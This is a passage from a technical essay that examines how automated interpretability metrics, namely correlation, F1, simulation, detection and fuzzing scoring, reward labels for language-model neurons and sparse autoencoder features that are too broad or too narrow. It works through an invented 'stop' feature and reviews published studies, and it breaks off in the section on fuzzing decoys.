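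Cosine similarity is correlation without the step of subtracting the averages. It passes the tests, but Oikarinen and colleagues advise against it because it changes when a unit's activations all shift by the same amount. Adding 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute neurons cut cosine similarity's score on a later test from 0.90 to 0.04. SAE features are zero at rest, so the problem should be much smaller for them. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which designs cheaper human evaluations of labels for vision neurons, follows the recommendation to use correlation, choosing Pearson correlation because it passes these tests.

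A metric that averages above 90% can still fail in one setting. On the Places365 output neurons, F1 and IoU dropped in only 57% of cases when half the labels were missing, and AUPRC in 84%, while correlation dropped in 99%. Oikarinen and colleagues don't explain this, but the reason may lie in the formula for F1. If a label matches far more inputs than the unit responds to, deleting half of its matches halves the true matches and nearly halves the denominator, so F1 barely changes. On the "stop" corpus, deleting a random half of the broad label's matches lowers F1 from 0.095 to 0.091, while correlation falls from 0.22 to 0.16. F1 may therefore be a poor way to compare labels that are all much too broad.

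### How large the drops are

Oikarinen and colleagues also calculated the expected drop in a score, which the table of percentages doesn't show. They did this for an ideal unit that is active exactly when its concept is present. Here $\gamma$ is the share of inputs on which the unit is active.

| Metric | Drop when half the labels are missing | Drop when labels are doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.5 | 0 |
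| Precision | 0 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | $\gamma/2$ | $\gamma$ |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.25 | $\gamma/(2(1-\gamma))$ |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | $\gamma/(2(2-\gamma))$ | 0.25 |

When a unit is active on a share $\gamma$ of all inputs, doubling the number of inputs its label matches adds false matches equal to another share $\gamma$, out of the $1-\gamma$ that are inactive. The true-negative rate falls by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and balanced accuracy falls by half that amount because the true-negative rate counts for half of the score. The drop in balanced accuracy is 0.056 when the unit is active on 10% of inputs, 0.005 at 1%, and 0.00005 at 0.01%, the rate of the "stop" feature. The drops in F1 and IoU don't depend on $\gamma$.

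Oikarinen and colleagues got the same numbers from simulations, running 1,000 trials with 500,000 inputs each at each of five activity rates between 0.01% and 49.9%. They also simulated metrics for which they had no exact formula. For rare units, correlation fell by about 0.146 on the rescaled range in both tests. Crall's limit predicts this, since halving either precision or recall takes correlation from 1 to $\sqrt{0.5}$, a drop of 0.293. Rescaling from a range of −1 to 1 halves that drop.

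Rarity also explains the differences between the real settings. Balanced accuracy passed the extra labels test on 100% of the bird-attribute detectors, whose concepts each appear in at least 5% of the images. On the GPT-2 neurons, the score dropped in only about 10% of cases. Balanced accuracy would fail the test on most SAE features. Setting the formula equal to the 0.001 cutoff gives an activity rate of 0.2%, and most of the features that Paulo and colleagues studied are active on less than 0.1% of the data.

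The cutoff is open to question. On the ImageNet output neurons, balanced accuracy counted as dropping in 23% of cases with a cutoff of 0.001, but in 99.8% with a cutoff of 0.0001. So it does usually rank the correct label above the doubled one, but only by a tiny margin. Oikarinen and colleagues reply that a metric should keep some minimum drop however rare the unit is, and that the drop in balanced accuracy shrinks towards zero as units get rarer. There is also a practical reason to agree with them, since scorers make mistakes and even a few will erase an advantage of 0.00005.

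Real labels are seldom perfect, so the analysis also covers units that only partly match their concept. For these units, accuracy can rise when it should fall. If a label has more false matches than true ones, deleting matches at random raises its accuracy. For the broad "stop" label, this raises accuracy from 0.9981 to 0.9990, even though it removes half of the true matches.

F1 passes because it combines precision and recall, each of which penalises errors that the other misses. Oikarinen and colleagues combined other such pairs, and this usually worked too. For example, the harmonic mean of balanced accuracy and inverse balanced accuracy passed both simulated tests. On the "stop" corpus, it gives the broad label 0.69 and the narrow one 0.89. Oikarinen and colleagues consider these combinations promising but not yet well tested.

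### Real categories instead of random ones

An explainer broadens a label by writing "animal" instead of "dog", not by adding random passages. To test whether random changes are a fair substitute for this kind of change, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on ImageNet with categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. For the extra labels test, they took 1,000 single-class neurons and replaced each neuron's concept with the smallest category that contains it. For the missing labels test, they took 400 neurons for broader categories and replaced each concept with its largest subcategory.

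The metrics that passed with random changes also passed with real categories. With real broader categories, F1 and correlation both dropped on more than 99% of neurons, and recall still dropped on none. With real subcategories, F1 dropped on 92% and correlation on 100%. Oikarinen and colleagues call the results essentially identical, which is fair about which metrics pass but too strong for some of the others. Balanced accuracy dropped on 0% of neurons with random additions and 65% with real categories, while AUROC dropped on 17% and 52%.

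This is probably because real categories are often more than twice the size of the concept. Each ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the images, so a category must contain at least three classes before balanced accuracy falls by more than 0.001. In a separate check on the ImageNet output neurons, tripling the concept at random produced a drop in 64% of cases, nearly the same figure. Balanced accuracy is therefore worst at detecting labels that are moderately too broad. It does fall when the error is large enough, but for a rare feature the label has to be extremely broad before the score falls much.

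### Picking the right label from a list

The tests above compare a correct label with a damaged copy. In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether a metric can pick the correct label out of a list. They used units with a known function, such as the output neuron for one ImageNet class, and scored every unit against every candidate label. A perfect metric would score every correct pair above every incorrect one. They summarised the result as an AUPRC over all pairs, where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0. They tuned settings such as the activation cutoff on 5% of the units and tested on the rest, across ten combinations of model, data and source of labels.

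Correlation had the highest average score at 0.877, followed by cosine similarity at 0.867, AUPRC at 0.841, and F1 and IoU, both at 0.814. Precision scored 0.804, balanced accuracy 0.798, AUROC 0.765 and recall 0.672. The metrics that pass the damage tests ranked highest, but the gap between F1 and precision is small. Correlation may do better than F1 because it uses activation strengths, whereas F1 needs a cutoff, and no single cutoff suits every unit.

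The average for recall combines very high and very low scores. On the ImageNet classifier with only the 1,000 single classes as candidates, recall, F1 and balanced accuracy all scored 0.999. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 broader categories, both as neurons and as candidate labels, recall fell to 0.083, balanced accuracy to 0.746, F1 to 0.876 and correlation to 0.940. For a neuron that responds to one breed of dog, the label "dog" gets full recall and so does the breed name, so recall can't be used to choose between them. On the two GPT-2 models, where the candidates were single tokens and none contained another, recall scored 0.975 and 0.995, close to correlation's 0.992 and 0.999.

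A metric that ignores false matches can thus look excellent as long as the test includes no broader labels. An explainer writing free-text labels can always choose a more general phrase, so the ImageNet result with broader categories is more relevant to SAE labels.

### What random deletion leaves out

Oikarinen and colleagues say that a metric that fails either of the two damage tests shouldn't be used alone, but one that passes both could still be bad. They are more cautious about the second experiment, because output neurons may differ from the hidden units that people want to label. None of the settings used SAE features, but the argument from rarity still applies to them because it depends only on how often a unit is active.

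The missing labels test also doesn't fully capture how narrow labels fail. It deletes matches at random, removing strong and weak activations alike, whereas real narrow labels tend to miss the weak ones, as the comparison of top passages with whole-range passages showed. The WordNet check doesn't address this, because the images in a subcategory aren't necessarily the ones that activate a neuron most strongly.

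Differences in activation strength can reverse the ranking of two labels. Suppose the 60 "don't stop" passages activate the feature with strength 1 and the 40 "can't stop" passages with strength 0.2. If each passage still counts only as a match or a non-match for a label, the correlation over the whole corpus is 0.99 for the narrow label and 0.87 for the correct one. The correct label scores lower because it predicts the same activation for both phrases. On this corpus, the narrow label has the higher correlation whenever "can't stop" activates the feature less than about 0.44 times as strongly as "don't stop". A scorer that predicted a lower value for "can't stop" would remove the problem, but the label "*stop* after *don't* or *can't*" doesn't indicate that the value should be lower.

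F1 has a similar weakness, which depends on the cutoff for counting a passage as active. Oikarinen and colleagues count only a top fraction of activations and usually choose the fraction that works best for each metric. If the cutoff on the "stop" corpus fell between the activations for the two phrases, the narrow label would have an F1 of 1 and the label that names both phrases would have 0.75. If every non-zero activation counted, the narrow label would have 0.75 and the label that names both would have 1.

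## Correlation scoring of token-by-token predictions

Correlation did well in those tests because Oikarinen and colleagues could compute it over every input. Doing the same for an SAE label would mean paying for a language model to read a whole corpus for each feature. Instead, the scorer usually reads about ten short excerpts, half of them chosen because they activate the feature strongly. That choice of excerpts largely determines which errors the correlation can detect.

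### How a scorer simulates a feature

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) introduced this method, called simulation scoring, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe the set-up in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through the model and picked the five with the highest activations for each neuron. GPT-4 wrote a label from those five, and a second copy of GPT-4 used the label to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some new excerpts. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations.

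Correlation scoring is a substitute for a more direct test called ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability* as the gold standard. Ablation scoring replaces the neuron's activations inside the model with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. The score is 1 if they don't change at all, and 0 if the simulated values change them as much as a constant average would. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, and Bills and colleagues found that correlation tracked it reasonably well.

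OpenAI reports in its summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* that over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority of labels scored poorly. A good label can still score low, because the scorer has to turn a phrase into dozens of numbers and may do it badly. When Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the scorer, GPT-4's labels for a set of relatively interpretable neurons averaged about 0.22. Five of the researchers, who didn't know which prompt had produced which label, rated labels for the same kind of neuron above 4 out of 5.

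High scores are the bigger problem for anyone choosing between a broad label and a narrow one.

### Why half the excerpts are the strongest ones

A feature that is active on 0.01% of passages has a 0.5% chance of being active on any of 50 random passages. If it is active on none of them, the true activations are all zero and the correlation is undefined. Researchers therefore score labels on a mixture of the most strongly activating excerpts and random ones, a method called top-and-random sampling. Paulo and colleagues call it standard in the literature and say it reduces variance with little compute but introduces bias.

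Atkinson and Feucht give a second reason for testing on the strongest excerpts. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short label can fit all their activations. Using only the strongest excerpts shows how well the method would work if each unit had a single meaning. This is a reasonable way to test a labelling method, but it deliberately leaves out a unit's other triggers, which are what a narrow label misses.

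*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the procedure to SAE features. GPT-4 wrote each label from five strongly activating fragments, and GPT-3.5 simulated the feature on five more such fragments and five random ones. Each fragment has 64 tokens, so the test covers 640 tokens. According to the paper, random fragments alone would be preferable in a large enough sample, but 640 random tokens would rarely include a strong activation of any but the most common features.

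The protocol's random fragments must also show "non-zero variation" in activation. Taken literally, this excludes every fragment where the feature is never active. The label "the word *stop*" could then lose points only if a fragment contained both a "stop" that activates the feature and one that doesn't. The protocol also skips any feature whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of its 50,000 fragments, or 0.04%. The example feature would be active in about five, so it would get no score.

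Later papers still follow this practice. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same protocol, with top-and-random scoring as the default. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) has GPT-4o simulate features on four top excerpts and four random ones.

### One formula, two samples

The "stop" example began as a criticism of this score. In their paper's contributions list, Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with finding the "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that labels were too broad. A year later, Gao and colleagues wrote that the score "disproportionately depends on recall", a criticism EleutherAI also made. Gao and colleagues expected the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become rarer and more specific.

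This seems to contradict the damage tests, in which correlation detected labels that were too broad on nearly every unit. Both findings are right because they concern different samples. Correlation depends on a label's precision, which in turn depends on how many inactive passages the sample contains. In the whole invented corpus, the broad label's precision is only 0.05. In a sample of 25 activating passages and 25 random ones, its precision is close to 1, because all 25 activating passages contain "stop", while the random ones contain an inactive "stop" only 0.05 times on average.

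The table gives correlations for three labels, calculated from the invented corpus rather than measured in an experiment. The calculation assumes that the scorer applies each label perfectly, that every activation has the same strength, and that no random passage contains "stop".

| Passages scored | "the word *stop*" (broad) | "*stop* after *don't*" (narrow) | "*stop* after *don't* or *can't*" (right) |
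|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 0.22 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 25 activating passages in the corpus proportions, 25 random | 1 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 25 activating passages that all contain "don't stop", 25 random | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the activating passages include 15 with "don't" and 10 with "can't". The narrow label misses the 10 with "can't" and scores 0.65, while the broad label scores the same as the correct one. The bias towards recall that Gao and colleagues describe therefore reverses the ranking from the whole corpus.

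The third row is closer to what top-and-random sampling does when a feature's strongest activations all come from one trigger. The narrow label then covers every activating passage in the sample, so all three labels score 1. The score therefore rewards recall on the strongest activations rather than on everything that activates the feature. An explainer that has seen only "don't stop" can write the narrow label and get a high score for it on more passages of the same kind.

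The random half of the passages does little to lower the broad label's score. The chance that at least one of the 25 random passages contains an inactive "stop" is about 5%, and if exactly one does, the score falls only to 0.96. With five random passages, as in the 2023 protocols, the chance of including one is 1%.

Simulation scores tokens instead of passages. Fifty passages of 64 tokens contain 3,200 tokens, nearly all of them inactive and correctly predicted to be inactive. The narrow label's score rises from 0.65 to 0.77, so token-level scoring penalises missed activations slightly less. The broad label still scores 1.

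### High-scoring labels put to the test

Oikarinen and colleagues included a top-and-random version of correlation in their damage tests, using 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 drawn at random. Doubling the number of inputs that matched the label lowered this score for only 60% of real units and 44% of simulated ones. When all inputs were drawn evenly, it lowered the correlation score for more than 99% of both. They explain that oversampling strong activations makes correlation behave more like recall.

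Their second experiment, which uses each metric to pick the right label from a list, had a similar result. Correlation's score fell from 0.877 to 0.661 under top-and-random sampling, close to recall's 0.672. Part of that drop may come from using only 50 inputs, since the test changed both the size and the make-up of the sample. Separating the two effects matters little in practice, because the studies that use top-and-random sampling also use small samples.

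Top-and-random correlation did better on the missing labels test, where its score dropped on 88% of real units and all simulated ones, but that doesn't mean it would penalise every narrow label. The test deletes matches at random, including some among the strongest activations, whereas a label that misses only the weaker "can't stop" passages would lose no matches among the top 25.

Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the about 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons, roughly the top 0.6%, whose labels had scored at least 0.8. They looked for false matches by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases covered by each label and put each into a sentence, then checking whether the neuron was active on it. They looked for missed activations by searching a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asking GPT-3.5 whether the label covered it. They checked the data by hand, found more than 95% of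 the sentences valid, and removed the invalid and ambiguous ones.

The average F1 was 0.56. Labels taken from other neurons scored zero, so the original labels did carry information, but much less than a score of 0.8 suggests. Across the 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. All of them had originally scored between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation. Within that range, though, a label scoring 0.95 was no more reliable than one scoring 0.8.

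Huang and colleagues explain the false matches with a calculation like the one for "stop". Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If a share $p$ of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that at least one of five random excerpts contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p.$$

For any particular year $p$ is tiny, so a label with a precision of 0.5 will nearly always get a perfect score.

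Their argument covers only precision, which averaged 0.64, but average recall was even lower, at 0.50. If the original score had favoured recall across all activations, labels chosen for high scores should have had high recall. The result makes more sense if the score favours recall on the strongest activations. In its summary, OpenAI claims only that a score of 0.8 means the label accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". Huang and colleagues applied a stricter standard by counting any activation above zero, so some of the missed activations may have been too weak to mean much.

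Small samples also make the score noisy. When van der Ben and colleagues redrew the activating examples, stable differences between features accounted for little of the variation in detection scores and none of it in simulation scores, where the estimated shares were −0.02 and −0.05. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Rewording the labels while keeping the examples fixed barely changed the scores, and the estimated shares were 0.86 and 0.93. Comparing two labels for one feature on the same excerpts is therefore safer than comparing the scores of two features. Sharing excerpts doesn't remove the bias, however, because neither label is penalised for errors that the excerpts can't reveal.

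### The price of a fairer sample

The obvious remedy is to simulate the feature on many more random passages, but few people do this because simulation uses so many tokens. In EleutherAI's figures from July 2024, scoring five examples by simulation took about 24,000 input tokens and 1,600 output tokens. Detection or fuzzing, which require a yes-or-no answer about each example, took about 780 input tokens and 12 output tokens.

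| Scoring method, five examples per feature | GPT-4o mini, per million features | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, per million features |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $4,700 | $96,000 |
| Detection or fuzzing | $125 | $2,540 |

Simulation cost about 38 times as much with either model. Prices have changed since 2024, but the gap comes mostly from the number of tokens, so it remains with cheaper models.

On the "stop" corpus, a sample needs about 1,600 random passages to have a 95% chance of including at least one inactive "stop". At EleutherAI's rate for GPT-4o mini, simulating that many would cost about $1.5 million per million features. Even then, the broad label would get a correlation of about 0.94, because the sample would contain about three inactive instances of "stop" alongside 25 active ones. Recovering the true value of 0.22 would also require weighting each passage by how much of the corpus it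 represents.

Weighting alone doesn't help when the random half is small. A sample of 25 random passages usually contains no inactive "stop" to weight more heavily. In the rare sample that includes one, it would represent about 40,000 passages, and the estimated correlation would drop to about 0.05, well below the true value.

Gao and colleagues considered precision too expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the scorer, so they replaced English labels with an improved version of Neuron to Graph. This method describes a feature with short token patterns in which some positions can be filled by any token. It starts from passages that activate the feature, finds the shortest ending of each that still produces at least half the original activation, and tests which tokens can be replaced. Checking these patterns against text doesn't require a language model, so both precision and recall take little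 compute to measure. One feature's patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so they were clearly too narrow. The method suits features like "don't stop" but would work poorly for a feature such as sarcasm because, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, it is much less expressive than English.

### Finding the right token

Simulation takes a lot of compute, but it tests whether the scorer can predict which tokens activate the feature. A scorer that judges whole passages can be right about a passage without knowing where in it the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues point out that SAE activations are so sparse that simulation mostly consists of finding the tokens with non-zero activations.

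Token-by-token scoring can penalize a label that identifies the right passages. Suppose the label is "the phrases *don't stop* and *can't stop*" and each word is one token. Within these phrases, the feature is active only on "stop", but the label doesn't specify that. On the sample of 25 activating and 25 random passages, a scorer that predicts activation on both words of each phrase gets a correlation of 0.70. A scorer that predicts activation on only the first word gets about zero. The broad label "the word *stop*" identifies the correct token and scores 1, although it would match 1,900 inactive passages in the full corpus.

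A low simulation score can mean that a label describes the right context but not the right token. This error matters to a reader who wants to know which word triggered a feature, but less to someone searching for passages on a topic. It is a separate error from describing too broad or too narrow a range of passages.

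## Detection scoring of whole passages

In detection scoring, the scorer only has to identify which passages activate a feature, not which tokens. The method uses so few tokens that researchers can test a label on hundreds of passages, including the weakly activating ones that top-and-random sampling leaves out.

### Five passages at a time

The scorer gets a label and five passages in shuffled order, and returns five digits, 1 for each passage it classifies as having the feature and 0 for each of the others. The standard test set of Paulo and colleagues has 100 activating passages, ten from each activation decile, and 100 random inactive ones, so a full test takes 40 prompts. The score is the share of correct answers.

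EleutherAI's earlier version used 50 activating passages, five from each decile, and 20 random inactive ones, so it reported balanced accuracy to correct for the uneven numbers. With 100 passages of each kind, accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same.

The passages have no marked words, so a scorer can't work out the answer from the position of the marks. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that this is often possible in stored fuzzing tests, even without reading the label.

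The scorer still has to decide what the label means, and the worked example in its prompt is little help. The example label is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The sample answer gives a 1 to a passage about a tight end and another about a tackle and a guard, but a 0 to a passage about a defensive end. The tackle and guard passage should get a 0 if "specifically" restricts the label to tight ends, and the defensive end passage should get a 1 if the word only introduces an example. Neither reading produces the sample answer, so the example doesn't show how to treat this very common kind of label.

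### The "stop" labels on the standard test

The calculation below uses the invented corpus and assumes that the scorer applies every label perfectly. Of the 999,900 inactive passages, 1,900 contain "stop", which is 0.19%. A random draw of 100 inactive passages is therefore expected to include 0.19 false matches for the broad label. Its expected score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(1 + (1-0.0019)\bigr) \approx 0.999.$$

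The feature has exactly 100 activating passages, so the test uses all of them. The narrow label misses the 40 with "can't stop" and scores $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6+1) = 0.80$. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical label far broader than "the word *stop*".

| Label | Activating passages matched, of 100 | False matches expected, of 100 | Detection score | Precision in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
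| "*stop* after *don't* or *can't*" (right) | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "the word *stop*" (broad) | 100 | 0.19 | 0.999 | 0.05 |
| "*stop* after *don't*" (narrow) | 60 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Fits every activation and a tenth of all other text | 100 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.001 |

The test includes all 40 of the narrow label's misses but, on average, only 0.2 of the broad label's 1,900 false matches. In 83% of draws, no passage contains "stop" while the feature is inactive, so the broad label gets the same score as the correct one. Even a label that fits a tenth of all English text scores much higher than the narrow label.

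The narrow label loses points only because the activating passages come from the whole activation range. Van der Ben and colleagues also call their test detection, but they compare the most strongly activating passages with random ones. All three "stop" labels could score about 1 on this test, as with top-and-random correlation. Detection scores can therefore penalise narrow labels in one paper but not in another.

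The scorer's own mistakes would also hide a penalty of 0.001. Being wrong about 1% of passages costs 0.01, ten times as much.

Detection is cheap enough to allow the larger random sample that is so expensive with simulation. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give for Llama 3.1 70B, scoring 1,600 random passages per feature would cost about $9,400 for 100,000 features. Those passages would include about three inactive instances of "stop". Scaling up that count would put the broad label's precision at about 0.05, but only with a near-perfect scorer. A scorer that wrongly accepted 1% of irrelevant passages would add 16 false matches to the three real ones, and the right label would then appear to have a precision of about 0.01.

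### Whether detection measures precision

The researchers who developed detection have given two accounts of what it measures. The 2025 paper says that it "measures both the precision and recall" of a label because the test includes inactive passages. EleutherAI's 2024 post says that detection, like simulation, is biased towards recall, and that random counterexamples are "a weak signal for precision".

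The paper's claim holds for the test set but not for the "stop" corpus as a whole. The broad label's precision is 0.998 on the 200 test passages, half of which activate the feature, but 0.05 in the corpus. A reader who wants to know how often the label will be right about ordinary text needs the corpus figure, and the detection score gives almost no information about it.

The paper's appendix agrees with the post. It notes that random inactive passages can't show whether a feature is active on a token everywhere or only in a certain context, because the token seldom appears in them. It suggests drawing counterexamples from similar features instead.

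The inactive passages do catch labels that fit a sizeable share of all text, since a label that matched everything would score 0.5. But the post's description is accurate for a label that is too broad because it leaves out a condition on the context, as "the word *stop*" does.

This gets worse as SAEs grow. Suppose a larger SAE splits the "stop" feature into one for "don't stop" and one for "can't stop". The label "the word *stop*" would still score about 0.999 for each, although its precision would fall to 0.03 for one and 0.02 for the other.

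McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, looked for shared labels in a public set of 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 of them, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. McCann argues that detection can't reveal this, because the scorer never has to tell a feature apart from its neighbours.

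Different features can correctly share a label. The 101 features come from two models and many layers, and several layers may well track plural nouns separately. But the annotators noted that some of these features are active in algebra or in scientific contexts, and for those, "plural nouns" is too broad in the same way as "the word *stop*". McCann didn't run any scoring, so the claim about detection depends on the argument, which the "stop" calculation supports.

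### A label that scores below chance

Detection scores are much lower for labels that leave the scorer unsure which passages they cover. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that the explainer labelled "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", adding that the tone is often formal or descriptive. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, where the scorer judges marked words, but only 0.43 on detection.

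Most of the feature's activations are on verbs in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax". In fuzzing, the verb was marked, and the scorer correctly accepted it. In detection, the same kind of sentence had no marks, and the scorer classified the feature as inactive. It also wrongly classified the feature as active in a passage about a neuroscientist who "calls the research a technologic tour de force".

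Accuracy is the average of recall and the share of inactive passages rejected, so a score of 0.43 means the two shares add up to 0.86. The scorer therefore said "active" for a larger share of inactive passages than of activating ones, by 14 percentage points. An irrelevant label can score about this low by chance. When Paulo and colleagues gave features labels taken at random from other features, a quarter of the scores were 0.45 or lower. A score of 0.43 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the label describes the opposite of the feature.

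The scorer rejected sentences that plainly contain a verb linking a subject to something, so it must have applied the label more narrowly than it was written, perhaps by looking for a descriptive tone. This narrower reading did no better than chance. A scorer that applied the label literally would have accepted nearly all the passages, activating or not, and scored about 0.5, because most passages of 32 tokens contain such a verb. The label is both too broad and too vague, and the detection score can't separate the two faults.

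Detection penalises a vague label only if its possible readings lead to different answers on the test passages. The two readings of "the word *stop*, specifically in *don't stop* and *can't stop*" would score 1 and 0.999. For the linking verbs, the readings lead to different answers on ordinary sentences, which make up most of the test.

### What counts as a good score

Paulo and colleagues report several baselines for the standard test. The table gives medians, with the range of the middle half of features.

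| What the scorer was tested on | Median detection score | Middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Labels taken at random from other features | 0.51 | 0.45–0.58 |
| An SAE with random, untrained weights | 0.54 | 0.50–0.59 |
| The 32 most active neurons per token, Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.53–0.64 |
| SAE with 16,000 features, Gemma 2 9B | 0.70 | 0.59–0.79 |
| SAE with 131,000 features, Gemma 2 9B | 0.74 | 0.63–0.85 |

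Trained features score well above the random baselines, so detection scores do reflect whether a label is related to its feature, but the ranges overlap. A quarter of the labels for the larger SAE scored 0.63 or less, while a quarter of the random labels scored 0.58 or more.

A low score can also result from the feature itself. The feature that makes a model produce words about reputation has no simple description in terms of its input. Its detection score was 0.6, and a better explainer might not have raised it.

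Very different labels can get the median score of 0.74. A label that matches 48% of the activating passages and none of the inactive ones gets 0.74. So does a label that matches every activating passage and 52% of the inactive ones, which means it fits about half of all English text. Most comparisons between SAEs rely on a single accuracy figure. Reporting accuracy separately for activating and inactive passages, as Paulo and colleagues do when they compare ways of choosing examples, would distinguish these labels without any more scoring.

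The rise from 0.70 to 0.74 between the smaller and the larger SAE is hard to interpret for the same reason. Features in the larger SAE may be easier to describe, but their labels could also have become less precise, as in the split of the "stop" feature, with little effect on the score.

### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs made partly of random numbers score almost as well as fully trained ones. The abstract reports interpretability scores of 0.87 for the partly random SAEs and 0.90 for the fully trained ones. This suggests that a high detection score doesn't show that an SAE has found real features of a model.

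The interpretability score was a form of detection. For each of 200 features per SAE, GPT-4o mini wrote a label from up to 15 of the most strongly activating passages. A second copy then used the label to judge whether each of 100 passages activated the feature. Half of the passages did, at varying strengths, and half did not. The score was the share of passages it judged correctly. As in the standard test, the inactive passages were picked at random, but there were half as many.

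It matters a great deal here which part of the SAE is random. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction for rebuilding the model's activations. The variant that nearly matched the trained SAE restricted only the decoder. Each feature's direction started out random, and training could turn it by no more than about 37 degrees. The results section reports a mean of 0.88 for this variant.

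Its encoder could still learn which text activated each feature, and an input label describes only that text. The variant with a random, fixed encoder is a more relevant comparison for labels. In that variant, training could adjust only the activation threshold and the decoder, and only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

The untrained random SAE of Paulo and colleagues fits the same pattern, with a median of 0.54. Together, the three results suggest that detection scores depend mostly on whether training has shaped when features are active. A test of input labels can reasonably measure this, but doing so doesn't show that a feature plays any part in the model's computation. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

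Loose negatives can't explain why the scores are so high. A mean accuracy of 0.88 means that, on average, the scorer recognized at least 76% of the active passages, which varied in activation strength, and rejected at least 76% of the inactive ones. The labels for the partly random SAE must therefore fit most of what activates its features.

Random negatives could explain why the trained and partly random SAEs scored so similarly. Suppose the trained SAE's labels were all as precise as the correct "stop" label, and the partly random SAE's labels were all as broad as "the word *stop*". With the same recall, their mean detection scores would differ by only 0.001. Korznikov and colleagues quote the label "terms related to measurements and quantities" from the partly random SAEs. Testing on random passages can't show whether that feature is active on measurements in general or only on, say, cooking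 quantities. Korznikov and colleagues tested only random negatives, so their results don't show whether the trained SAE would score higher if the negatives resembled the activating passages. The difference they found, 0.02 or 0.03, comes from a single run and could be partly noise.

Van der Ben and colleagues compared three types of fully trained SAE. The type of SAE accounted for at most 11% of the variation in detection scores, while the choice of corpus accounted for 50% on the same model. Detection scoring may be too coarse to rank SAEs that all have trained encoders.

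Another kind of random baseline randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, some with their normal weights and some with random ones. They mainly report fuzzing scores, which were often similar for the two, and so were their detection scores. When they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, leaving no consistent pattern to find, fuzzing scores fell to near chance.

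This case has an explanation that doesn't involve loose negatives. Features in the random models tended to be active on one or a few tokens, whereas features in the later layers of trained models were spread over more. A label that names a token is easy to write and can be completely accurate for a feature like those in the random models. So "the word *stop*" could be the right label for a feature in a random model and have a precision of 0.05 for a feature in a trained one. Detection would score it about 1 in both cases.

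## Fuzzing scoring of marked words

A detection scorer can classify a passage correctly without identifying which word activates the feature. Fuzzing also tests whether the scorer can identify that word. The scorer gets passages with some tokens marked by double angle brackets and must judge whether the feature is active on those tokens. Some marks are correct, and others are decoys on tokens where the feature is inactive. EleutherAI borrowed the name from software testing, where fuzzing means feeding a program irregular input to expose its weak points.

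### The scorer's instructions

In the version that Paulo and colleagues use, the scorer judges five shuffled passages at a time, as in detection. According to the prompt, all, some or none of the passages may be correctly marked. A passage counts as correct only if every marked token fits the label.

That rule makes fuzzing penalise missed activations more than false matches when a feature is active on several tokens per passage. Suppose it is active on three, and the label covers 90% of all the tokens that activate it. If the misses are independent, the scorer accepts only 73% of the correctly marked passages. It accepts a decoy with three marked tokens only if all three fit the label. Even with a label that fits one token in ten of ordinary text, it would accept only one such decoy in a thousand.

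The prompt's worked example reuses the detection prompt's label about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". This time the sample answer accepts marks on "running backs", "tackle" and "guard" as well as "tight end", so "specifically" doesn't restrict the label to tight ends. A scorer that follows this example will read such labels broadly. For the label "the word *stop*, specifically in *don't stop* and *can't stop*", it would accept a mark on any "stop".

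### Two ways to make decoys

In its 2024 post, EleutherAI put the decoys inside activating passages. It drew seven passages from each activation decile and marked five correctly and two incorrectly, giving 50 correctly marked passages and 20 decoys. In each decoy, it marked random tokens on which the feature was inactive, matching the average number of marked tokens per passage. Since every passage in this test activates the feature, the scorer can't spot the decoys by their topic.

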